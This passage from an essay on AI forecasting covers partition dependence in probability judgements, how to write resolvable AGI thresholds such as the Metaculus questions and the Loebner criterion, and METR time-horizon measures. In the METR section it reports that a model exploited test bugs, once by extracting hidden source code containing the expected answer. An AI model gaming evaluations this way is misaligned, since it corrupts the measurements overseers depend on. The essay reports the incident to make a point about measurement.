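They attribute this to people thinking of a category in terms of its typical members. Mentioning tarantulas adds nothing, because students already have them in mind. Mentioning horses adds a very unlikely case, which lowers the result if people average the support for the cases they consider instead of adding it up. The paper also mentions that people who had read about an outspoken, socially conscious woman called Linda thought "Linda is a journalist" had more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". The second description can't be less probable, because it includes everything in the first.

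Including an example in an AI question could raise or lower the probability that respondents give. Someone who finds a military takeover by AI far-fetched might think "AI takes control of the world's armies, or people lose control in some other way" is less likely than "people lose control". Question writers describing a broad category should either use examples that most respondents would have thought of anyway or leave examples out.

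### The pull towards equal shares

People also seem to give every outcome on a list some probability just because it is listed. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 by asking one question in two forms. In the first, they asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two outcomes, yes and no. In the second, they asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes, one for each day. Someone with no information who gives every outcome an equal probability will answer 1/2 to the first and 1/7 to the second. Psychologists call this equal split the ignorance prior, and they use "partition dependence" for the tendency of people's probability estimates to change with the list of outcomes.

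Ding and Feldman (2025) summarise the original results in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. On three questions of this kind, 49% of answers to the longer-list wording were exactly the equal share for that list, compared with 19% for the two-outcome wording. The effect remained when people had relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter for a job candidate, people gave a median chance of success of 40% with the two-outcome wording and 23% with the longer-list wording. In another study, the event covered more than half of the entries on the longer list, and this time the longer-list wording produced the higher average, 72% against 61%.

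Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. They found partition dependence in most of the probability questions, including the one about the job candidate, but it was weaker than in 2003. They found no consistent effect in one of the three original questions or in the study where people chose whether to take a bet. The effect is real, but a forecaster shouldn't assume it is always large.

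In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Robert Clemen suggest that people start by assigning equal probabilities to all the listed events, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected experts in decision analysis, whose job includes collecting probabilities from other people.

A simple model, which *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* sets out, treats the judged probability as a weighted average of the equal share and the probability that the evidence supports:

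*J* = *λ* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *λ*) × *p*

Here *J* is the judged probability, *n* is the number of outcomes on the list, *p* is the supported probability, and *λ* is the weight on the equal share, from 0 to 1. Farah's evidence supports 15% for AGI. With equal weights (*λ* = 0.5) and a list of just "AGI" and "no AGI", she says

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 15% = 32.5%.

With a list of five outcomes, one of which is AGI, she says

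0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 15% = 17.5%.

Her answer has almost halved, although her evidence is the same and she forgot nothing.

The Tel Aviv figures allow a rough estimate of *λ*. Each doctor compared one prognosis with everything else, so the equal share was one half each time. The four supported probabilities add up to 1, so the four judged ones should add up to 4 × *λ*/2 + (1 − *λ*) = 1 + *λ*. They added up to 1.64, so *λ* averages about 0.64. If *λ* were 0.64 for every prognosis, no answer could fall below 32%, but the doctors gave the two worst prognoses 14% and 26%. *λ* must therefore be lower for some outcomes than for others, and the model is only an approximation.

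The tendency to give every entry an equal share can't fully explain the fault-tree results either. On the full tree, "other" and the three branches that the short tree omitted made up four of the seven entries. On the short tree, "other" was one of four. Even someone who ignored all evidence and gave every entry an equal share would have cut the total for these causes only from 57% to 25%, a drop of 32 points. The students' totals fell by 33 and 38 points, and they clearly weren't ignoring the evidence, because they gave the battery far more than mischief. They must also have forgotten some causes or failed to count them. Fox and Clemen argue that forgetting can't fully explain partition dependence either, so a forecaster needs to look out for both.

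### How different lists distort the same forecast

The table applies the model to Farah's evidence with equal weights. Where a list divides an outcome into three parts, those parts are equally likely.

| List | AGI | In between | Clear no |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence supports | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| AGI; no AGI | 32.5% | 67.5% for both together | |
| AGI; in between; clear no | 24.2% | 46.7% | 29.2% |
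| AGI; three kinds of in-between; clear no | 17.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Three routes to AGI; in between; clear no | 37.5% | 40% | 22.5% |

Adding a single entry for the intermediate outcomes brings the forecast for AGI closer to 15%, but forecasters give that entry too little probability. They treat it like "all other problems" on the fault tree, a catch-all category that contains most of the possibilities but is given only as much probability as a single one. Dividing the entry into three corrects this underestimate.

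The last two lists both have five entries, but the figure for AGI is 20 points higher in the list that divides AGI into three. An event that takes up *k* of the *n* entries has an equal share of *k*/*n*, so a forecaster who describes three ways of reaching AGI and only one way of falling short will exaggerate the chance of AGI. A forecaster who describes many obstacles and only one route to AGI will understate it.

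A longer list can also make a good forecast worse. Suppose the evidence of another forecaster, George, supports a 60% chance of AGI by 2035. With the two-way list he says 55%, which is only slightly too low. With a list that has one entry for AGI and four for other outcomes, he says 40%. In the model, the error for a single entry is

*J* − *p* = *λ* × (1/*n* − *p*).

Listing only yes and no tends to raise the estimated probability of an outcome when the evidence supports a figure below 50%, and to lower it when the evidence supports a figure above 50%. Leaving out the intermediate outcomes can therefore make people either overestimate or underestimate the chance that AGI will come soon.

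Asking for a range doesn't remove the bias. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which the lower and upper probabilities people gave also depended on the number of listed outcomes. A range such as Clara's "25% to 70%" can therefore reflect the list she used as well as the vagueness of "AGI".

### A 20-sided die and fifty-fifty

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue that forecasters overrate the chance of transformative AGI partly because they neglect the outcomes that fall short of it. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI as something like AI that can quickly and cheaply learn nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They list developments that wouldn't meet this definition on their own, including vehicles that automate every driving job, warehouses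 with almost no human workers, and language models that read and write as well as people. Superhuman AI that costs too much to use widely wouldn't meet it either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders blame much of the confusion about timelines on a human tendency to "think in sweeping categorical terms". They multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps to reach an estimate of 0.4%, while the contest's judges gave probabilities of about 10% to 45%.

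The paper's appendix uses the example of a 20-sided die. The result of a roll is either "20" or "not 20", but it would be a mistake to conclude that the chance of a 20 is 50%, because "not 20" covers nineteen faces. People who give AGI about even odds because it will either arrive or not are making the same mistake, and listing the outcomes in between would help them see it.

A fair twenty-sided die has a 5% chance of landing on 20 because its faces are equally likely and only one of them shows that number. If twelve faces showed 20, the die would still have twenty faces, but the chance would be 60%. The possible futures of AI don't come as a fixed set of equally likely outcomes. One person could list transformative AGI and nineteen ways of falling short of it, while another could list nineteen ways of reaching it and one of falling short. Neither list is evidence about AI. The die is a good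 argument against choosing 50% by default, but it gives no reason to choose 5%.

It is hard to tell from the contest's numbers whether the judges made this mistake. With equal weights and a two-way list, a judge whose evidence supported only 0.4% would say 25.2%, and a judge whose evidence supported 20% would say 35%. Both answers are within the panel's range. To find out whether the judges had overlooked the intermediate outcomes, someone would have to ask them again with a longer list.

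If we don't know what a superintelligent AI would do, we can get almost any estimate of humanity's chance of survival, depending on which possibilities we treat as equally likely. Some people treat survival and extinction as equally likely and defend 50% as the honest response to ignorance. But if every number of survivors from zero to eight billion is equally likely, the chance of extinction is about one in eight billion. If each person instead has an independent 50% chance of survival, about half of humanity survives and extinction is practically impossible.

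Using a continuous scale instead of a list doesn't help, because there is more than one way to spread probability over the scale that looks impartial. Suppose someone knows only that in 2043, AI that can replace a human worker will cost between $1 and $625 an hour to run, and wants the probability that it costs less than $25, the limit that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use. If every dollar amount is equally likely, the answer is 24/624, or about 4%. But if ranges with the same ratio are equally likely, so that a cost between $1 and $2 is as likely as one between $100 and $200, the answer is 50%, because $25 is 25 times $1 and $625 is 25 times $25.

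So no partition is neutral, except where there is a physical symmetry like that of a die, but some distort less than others. According to the model, the error disappears when every entry has the same supported probability, so it helps to divide very likely outcomes and merge very unlikely ones. But the forecaster has to guess the probabilities to draw up such a list. If Farah wrongly thinks that AGI has a 30% chance and builds a list of outcomes that she thinks are each about 30% likely, the pull towards equal shares will keep her near 30%.

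### Whether intermediate states last

A better reason than ignorance for listing only two outcomes is that intermediate states may be unstable. AI that can do most of the work of AI research could help its developers build AI that can do the rest. A company that has automated 80% of its work has a strong incentive to automate the remainder, especially if its competitors are doing so. People who have lost half of their influence to AI systems have less power to defend the other half, but if they notice in time, they may take back control altogether. On this view, the world will spend a short time between the extremes and then settle in one of them, so a forecast of the distant future can leave out the middle.

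*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* describes a forecast of this kind, which it attributes in simplified form to the LessWrong forum. In this forecast, an incredibly powerful AI arrives, and then either everyone dies or there is something close to utopia, depending on whether people have solved the alignment problem (getting AI to do what people want). A graph of the value of the future then has two peaks, near 0% and near 100%. The essay's own curve is much more spread out. It predicts a slower build-up, in which weaker AI systems change the world and make it more resilient before any system could permanently disempower humanity. It also predicts that AI will be superhuman at mathematics and science but not at everything, and that the future will remain a compromise between many parties, with people able to trade with AI systems.

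These are reasons to think that the world will enter an intermediate state, and the hope of trade and compromise is also a reason to think that it could stay there. The essay offers them only as a quick list, though, and the pressures towards an extreme could still win in the end. The disagreement is largely about a rate. If an intermediate state has a probability *h* of ending in any given year, the chance that it lasts at least *t* years is

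(1 − *h*)*ᵗ*.

Somebody who calls an intermediate outcome unstable should say roughly how long they expect it to last, because "unstable" could describe outcomes that last for very different lengths of time. If an outcome that exists in 2035 has a 10% chance of ending each year, it has a 59% chance of lasting until 2040 and a 0.1% chance of lasting until 2100. If it has a 2% chance of ending each year, it has a 27% chance of lasting until 2100.

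It also matters whether a question is about passing through an intermediate state, being in one on a certain date, or ending in one, because these can have very different probabilities. Farah might think there is a 90% chance that the world passes through such a state at some point, a 60% chance that it is in one at the end of 2035, and a 1% chance that it stays in one permanently. The argument from instability applies only to the last figure, so it is no reason to leave intermediate states out of a forecast for 2035, when a government might have to pay for retraining or decide what AI systems may control.

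Even for a very long-run forecast, Farah has to think about what happens in the intermediate worlds, because her probability of AGI depends on how many of them eventually reach it. Suppose, for simplicity, that worlds with a clear yes or a clear no in 2035 stay that way, and that all the intermediate ones eventually become one or the other. If three quarters of them reach AGI, her long-run probability of AGI is 15% + 45% = 60%. If only a quarter do, it is 15% + 15% = 30%.

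### Building the list

The following procedure is designed to reduce both forgetting and the pull towards equal shares.

1. **Choose a date and what the list describes at that date.** It could be the state of the world on 31 December 2035, the highest level AI has reached by then, or the state in which things finally settle. A list that mixes these will have overlapping entries. For example, a future with partial automation in 2031 and AGI in 2034 would fit both "partial automation" and "AGI".
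2. **Write down a clear yes and a clear no, then fill in the middle.** The borderline cases from the earlier sorting exercise are a good start. AI that can do everything but is too expensive, and AI that is cheap but unreliable at half its tasks, need separate entries because their consequences differ.
3. **Test the list on about ten invented futures.** Each should fit exactly one entry. If a future fits two, the boundary between them needs work, and if it fits none, an entry is missing.
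4. **Open up the catch-all category.** Write down what it contains and estimate the main items separately. If one of them has more than a few per cent, give it an entry of its own.
5. **Describe the entries in similar detail.** Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of specificity. A paragraph about AGI next to the two words "something else" invites a high figure for AGI.
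6. **Estimate the probabilities and make them add up to 100%.**
7. **Repeat the estimate with a list that divides the same possibilities differently.** It is best to give the second list to other people with similar knowledge. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model how people's answers to earlier questions pull on their later ones, so someone who fills in both lists may just repeat their first answer.

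The last step also makes it possible to estimate *λ*. Suppose Farah's team divides into two groups. One uses a list with AGI as one of five entries and gives it 17.5%. The other uses a list in which three of the five entries are routes to AGI, and their total for AGI is 37.5%. The equal share for AGI rose from 20% to 60% and the answers rose by 20 points, so

*λ* = (37.5 − 17.5) / (60 − 20) = 0.5.

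Rearranging the model then gives the supported probability:

*p* = (17.5% − 0.5 × 20%) / 0.5 = 15%.

Results from real people will be much less tidy, because the groups will differ in other ways and *λ* varies between outcomes. Before using the formula, the team should compare the groups' reasoning, since one list may have reminded its group of a possibility that the other group missed. If so, both groups should add it and estimate again. If the totals still differ by 20 points, the team can publish 15% as a rough correction, alongside the two original totals.

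## Writing a threshold that can be judged

A list of possible outcomes helps only if people can later tell which one happened. Farah gives AGI 15% and the intermediate outcomes 60%, but if her colleagues disagree about which outcome the AI systems of 2035 match, nobody will know how good her forecast was.

Decision analysts check the wording of a question with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future could answer it without interpreting its terms or asking what they mean. "Will there be AGI by the end of 2035?" fails, because the clairvoyant could describe everything that every system will do and still not know whether to say yes.

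Making the question more concrete isn't always enough. Suppose Farah asks whether AI will be able to do a customer-service agent's job by the end of 2035. The clairvoyant would want to know how many mistakes it may make, whether a supervisor may step in, whether it counts if it costs ten times an agent's salary, and whether anyone has to be using it. A version that deals with all this might read:

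> By 31 December 2035, will any company that employed over 1,000 customer-service agents in 2026 state in an annual report that, over a full year, it closed at least 95% of customer enquiries with no human involvement?

The clairvoyant can answer that question, but it is no longer quite what Farah wanted to know. A company could reach 95% with a bad system by closing enquiries before customers were satisfied. The answer could also be no despite an excellent system, if the law entitled every customer to speak to a person or if no company published the figure.

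Real judges also know much less than a clairvoyant. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the group's definition of a "leading lab" as one that has carried out a training run in the past two years within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. This is precise, but a judge can apply it only by knowing the size of the largest run, and the essay warns that this information may not be available in future. A question writer therefore has to ask whether the facts would settle the question and whether anyone will be able to find them.

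### The first "weakly general" AI

One of the best-known attempts to pin down AGI is a question on Metaculus: "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To count, a single system must meet four criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises them:

1. It passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a program and try to tell which is which.
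2. It scores at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice questions that require knowledge about the world.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages.
4. It explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, from the screen and the standard controls, with less than 100 hours of play.

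In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met, with only the Atari game left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

This count is a little generous, because the question requires one system to do everything and Mollick's three achievements belong to three different models. That may not matter much, since a newer model can presumably do what GPT-3 did. A bigger problem is the SAT criterion, which requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. AI companies rarely list the text they train on, so outsiders can't check. A clairvoyant could apply this condition, but a real judge must either trust the company or ignore the condition.

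The median Metaculus forecast moved earlier and then, oddly, returned to 2028 after several years of very fast progress in AI. In October 2022 the median was 2028. It had moved to 18 October 2025 by the time somebody opened a market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. In June 2026 the Metaculus question was still open and the median was 23 June 2028, with the middle half of the forecast running from November 2026 to March 2032.

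The most likely explanation is the Atari game. When a milestone requires several tests, its date is the date of the last one:

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄).

The probability of meeting all four criteria by some date cannot exceed the probability of meeting the hardest one. If three are certain and the fourth has a 30% chance, the whole milestone has a 30% chance, however capable AI becomes in other ways. *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from the 1980s, was once a famous challenge for programs that learn by trial and error, because the player has to do a lot before earning any points. AI companies have since turned to language models and have little reason to spend money on the game. The forecast was meant to be about general intelligence, but it now depends largely on whether somebody tests a modern system on this game. One Manifold trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 for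 this reason and because a single system has to meet all the criteria.

One remedy is to require only three of the four tests. If each has an independent 80% chance of being passed by some date, the chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴ = 41%, but the chance of passing at least three is 82%. The tests aren't actually independent, which would usually make the gap smaller. As with Marcus and Brundage's eight tasks out of ten, though, a system could qualify while failing the test that matters most. A question writer could instead let forecasters replace a test that people have lost interest in, but then nobody would know in advance what they were forecasting.

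### How the Loebner medal became hard to judge

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest. The most humanlike program won a bronze medal, and the first program that could pass as a person in text conversation would win a silver medal. No program ever won the silver medal, and the last contest took place in 2019.

The weak AGI question requires a system to pass a test of the type that would win the medal, not to win the medal itself. While the contest was running, a judge could look up what that involved. Now the judge has to decide how long the conversations should be, who should ask the questions, and how often the program has to succeed to pass "reliably". Metaculus's administrators looked at old transcripts, saw that contestants had faced Winograd schema questions, and concluded that the criterion required an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. This reading was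 sensible, but it wasn't in the original question, and a forecaster who had pictured a friendly chat with a member of the public would have had to revise their forecast.

This choice decides whether the criterion is easy or hard. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A good interrogator can learn what current systems are bad at and ask about that, whereas an exam paper stays the same while AI improves. Mollick counted this criterion as met while the Atari game was still unmet. Both views are reasonable if they refer to different tests.

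Two other questions relied on the same prize. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters, whose median forecast was 60%. By December 2024 it had closed to new forecasts but had not yet been resolved.

The other question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), had a threshold that seemed impossible to misunderstand, because a contest either awards a medal or doesn't. But it closed as "Ambiguous" in March 2025, most likely because there was no longer a contest to award anything. The question had opened in September 2021, two years after the last contest. Its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031 and only a 0.5% chance of a date after 2100. They had thought about how soon a chatbot would be good enough and had hardly considered that the contest might end first.

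A rule that relies on an institution stays clear only as long as the institution exists and keeps its methods the same. Anyone writing a rule that cites a prize, a benchmark or a government statistic should therefore name a substitute and state what happens if neither is available.

### The stricter AGI question

Metaculus has a second question with a higher bar, about the first "general" AI system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of its criteria. A single system has to

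- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions when fitted with suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90% on a large set of multiple-choice questions from many fields
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt.

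At least some people must be able to do each of these, but a typical graduate needn't be able to. The median forecast was 2040 in October 2022, September 2032 in March 2026 and February 2033 in June 2026. The gap between the weak and strong medians shrank from about twelve years to less than five.

This question specifies its Turing test in much more detail, including that judges should ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. But it also introduces a conjunction problem, because a system must meet every criterion. A system could do every office job and still fail to resolve the question because nobody had connected it to robot hands. A company could also train a robot on thousands of model kits and meet the second criterion, even if the robot lacked the general ability that the criterion is meant to test.

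Another question, about a long Turing test alone, shows how many details such a test needs. Its writer defined "long" as at least two hours and required every judge to have an expert understanding of how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With one AI and five people, the AI could pass even if half of the judges correctly ranked it as the least human of the six, which is three times the one-in-six rate expected from random guessing. That may be a reasonable standard, but few people would guess it from the phrase "passes a Turing test".

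### Leaving the decision to experts

Even precise criteria can't cover every case, so most rules leave some decisions to a judge. In the strong question, a Turing test counts only if Metaculus's administrators think it was well designed, and demonstrations count if they are "sufficiently similar" to the ones described. The question can also resolve without a demonstration, through either a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts.

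An expert can judge cases that the rules don't cover and can refuse to count a trick. But a forecaster then has to predict the expert's threshold as well as the technology, as the tournament's participants did when they forecast what Nick Bostrom would say. The Manifold market on weak AGI was to resolve yes if "industry experts" agreed that it had arrived. One trader refused to bet because such experts are biased, and asked for a definition instead. The criticism is fair, since the rule didn't specify which experts would decide or how many of them had to agree. A vote by three named people by a stated deadline would be much clearer, even if all three used the word "AGI" loosely. They could make their votes easier to predict by publishing their verdicts on ten invented systems before anyone makes a forecast.

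People also judge the precise questions by their own vague standards. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* reflects its creator's worry that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities, could meet all of Metaculus' criteria. It resolves according to whether the creator feels comfortable calling the successful system AGI. It stood at 76%, though with very few traders. Anyone who agrees with that estimate thinks the strong question will probably resolve yes before AGI exists.

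### Task length at 50% and 80% reliability

A question with a number in it can still leave out other numbers that matter. METR's time horizons are a good example, because people often use them to write AI thresholds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model would succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed four times out of five. To find them, METR runs a model on over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve of success against task length. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

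P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two figures determine the curve, with *β* at about 0.8, and we can use it to calculate the horizon for any other level of reliability.

| Required reliability | GPT-5's horizon |
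|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But the table shows that "AI that can do an hour's work" isn't a precise threshold, because GPT-5 meets it at 50% reliability but not at 80%.

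An article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), reports an even wider gap for GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon falls from 12 hours at 50% reliability to 70 minutes at 80%. These figures are doubtful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites an account in The Information that in METR's 20 November update, Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Twelve hours is also the 50% figure that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from another company. Still, if both of Huxiu's figures are right for any one model, that model would count as able to do a full day's work at the 50% threshold but not even a morning's at the 80% threshold.

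Even "50% reliability" has more than one meaning. It could mean that a model has an even chance of succeeding at each task of a certain length, or that it always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the rest. METR says that actual results fall between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the others. The two meanings are very different for an employer, because people can learn not to give a model the tasks it always fails.

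The rule also has to cover cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated these attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. Without a rule for treating such attempts, a question about whether Sol's horizon exceeded 100 hours would have had no answer.

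The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, treating the time people need for each task as an estimate. If all the recorded times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28–47%.

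These choices change the horizon a lot, so they also move the date on which AI is forecast to cross a fixed threshold. Cotra notes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. But growth has sped up, and METR estimates that horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. If they keep growing at this faster rate, a choice that changes the horizon by a factor of *k* moves the date by 4 × log₂ *k* months.

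| Choice | Factor | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| 80% reliability instead of 50% (GPT-5) | 5.5 | 10 months |
| How to treat cheating (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 24 or more | 18 months or more |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 either way | 5 months either way |
| Counting failed human attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 | 1 to 2 months |

None of this would matter much for a forecast about 2050, but the treatment of cheating could by itself decide a question that closes next year. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a question about the rate of growth would be safer than one about the level.

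The four-month rule is only rough, because multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Very long horizons are also hard to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

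A rule based on time horizons should therefore specify the reliability level, the version of the task suite, the treatment of cheating, and whether the estimate or the bottom of its confidence interval has to pass the threshold. It should also specify the software around the model, since ARC Prize gives Astra two different headline scores depending on that software.

### When the proxy and the milestone come apart

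A question that gets all of this right can still measure the wrong thing. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. Most jobs aren't like that, and METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people assess the work as a whole. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended work. In one exercise, models had to design new tests of AI for METR to use. METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although the same generation of models could finish week-long software tasks.

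Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap when it tested six models on real tasks of its own. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities. A forecasting question based on that index could have resolved yes for a model that fell short of this standard.

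Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks this problem affects every measure. Each one tracks something related to AI capability but clearly not identical to it, so a steady rise in the measure could reflect a sudden jump or very slow progress in the capability. Changes in the world can also weaken the link between a measure and the capability. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* gives the example of a question about the share of today's restaurant jobs that machines can do, which would miss a new kind of restaurant with a menu and layout designed for machines from the start.

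Toby Ord makes a stronger objection, which is that he knows of no crisp definition that serves his purpose. He forecasts transformative AI mainly to work out how long people have to solve alignment or pause AI development. His examples of the threshold include AI that could take over if it were misaligned and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. A critic replied that these are as vague as AGI and will also become less useful as we approach them. Ord agreed that they are vague, but had no verifiable substitute. If he forecast the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs instead, he would need a second forecast of how that date relates to the deadline for alignment. He would also have to worry about the last 1% of jobs, which people might keep doing for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as legal responsibility or personal relationships.

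The worry about the last 1% is the easier one to answer, because a question writer can use 90%. The need for a second forecast is real, and we can write it down. If *R* is a yes under the rule and *M* is what the forecaster cares about, then

P(*M*) = P(*R*) × P(*M* given *R*) + P(not *R*) × P(*M* given not *R*).

Suppose *R* is the automation of 90% of today's fully remote jobs by 2035, and *M* is lasting mass unemployment by then. Farah gives *R* a 40% chance. She thinks *M* has a 60% chance if *R* happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so her probability of *M* is 24% + 6% = 30%. George also gives *R* a 40% chance, but he expects most displaced workers to find other work, so he gives *M* only a 20% chance if *R* happens. Like Farah, he gives *M* a 10% chance if *R* doesn't happen, so his probability of *M* is 8% + 6% = 14%. Someone who saw only their forecasts of *R* would miss their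 disagreement about *M*.

But Ord can't avoid this second step by forecasting *M* directly, because anyone who gives a probability of mass unemployment is already judging what AI will be able to do and what would follow from it. Splitting the forecast makes both judgements explicit, and a judge can at least score the first. *M* is still vague, so the conditional probabilities are too. The split is worthwhile only if the probabilities of *M* with and without *R* are far apart. If they were about equal, Farah would learn almost nothing about unemployment from a perfect forecast of *R*, however carefully she had worded the question.

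Forecasters can also use several proxies at once. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* recommends combining a few overlapping questions into an index, as in *Future Indices*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The questions might cover remote jobs, wages and the price of AI labour. No single failure, such as an abandoned contest or a neglected video game, can then spoil the whole forecast. The essay notes that this costs more, that very similar questions are dull to answer, and that some concepts, such as "disempowering humanity", remain very ambiguous anyway. Somebody also has to choose how to weight the questions, and people who care about different consequences will choose different weights.

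## Breaking a milestone question into parts

Farah's forecast of mass unemployment was a small decomposition, since she built it from a forecast of automation. Forecasters break up larger questions in the same way. The parts may be less vague than the whole, different experts can estimate different parts, and a reader who rejects the overall forecast can find the part they disagree with.

### Levels, stages and scenarios

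The simplest method is to ask about several levels of one quantity, which gives a set of nested thresholds. If *X* is the level AI reaches and *x*₁ < *x*₂ < *x*₃, then

P(*X* ≥ *x*₁) ≥ P(*X* ≥ *x*₂) ≥ P(*X* ≥ *x*₃).

Suppose Farah forecasts the share of today's fully remote jobs that AI will automate by the end of 2035, giving a 65% chance of at least half, 40% of at least 90% and 20% of at least 99%. Reaching a higher threshold can't be more likely than reaching a lower one. The difference between the probabilities for two thresholds is the chance that the share lands between them, so Farah's forecast implies a 25% chance that AI automates at least half of the jobs but less than 90%.

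This method suits a vague milestone because readers can choose their own threshold and find the answer for it. It fails when the levels aren't on one scale. Metaculus's strong AGI question could resolve before its weak one, even though the two seem nested, because a system could assemble the model Ferrari and meet the other strong criteria without anyone having tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the weak question requires.

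A sequence of stages multiplies the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have occurred:

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*).

Breaking a milestone question into parts works best when the milestone needs several different things to happen and the evidence on them comes from different fields. Sarma and colleagues, for example, distinguish the capability of AI from its deployment and from the transformation of society. A computer scientist could estimate the first and an economist the other two. The typical failure is that multiplying the parts' probabilities gives a result that is much too low. Vagueness also compounds across the parts. If each of three stages has a probability of 50% on a strict reading and 80% on a loose one, the product can range from 12.5% to 51%.

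The third method uses a partition of the future into scenarios, whose probabilities add up to 1. The forecaster then estimates the chance of the milestone *M* in each scenario *S*:

P(*M*) = P(*S*₁) × P(*M* given *S*₁) + P(*S*₂) × P(*M* given *S*₂) + …

George might see a 25% chance that governments restrict the training of large AI models. He gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance if they do and a 70% chance if they don't, so his overall probability is 7.5% + 52.5% = 60%. This form is the most useful for policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast alone about whether a given action would change that probability, and they recommend asking how timelines differ between scenarios. The usual mistakes are leaving out a scenario and giving the listed ones probabilities that are too similar.

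### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

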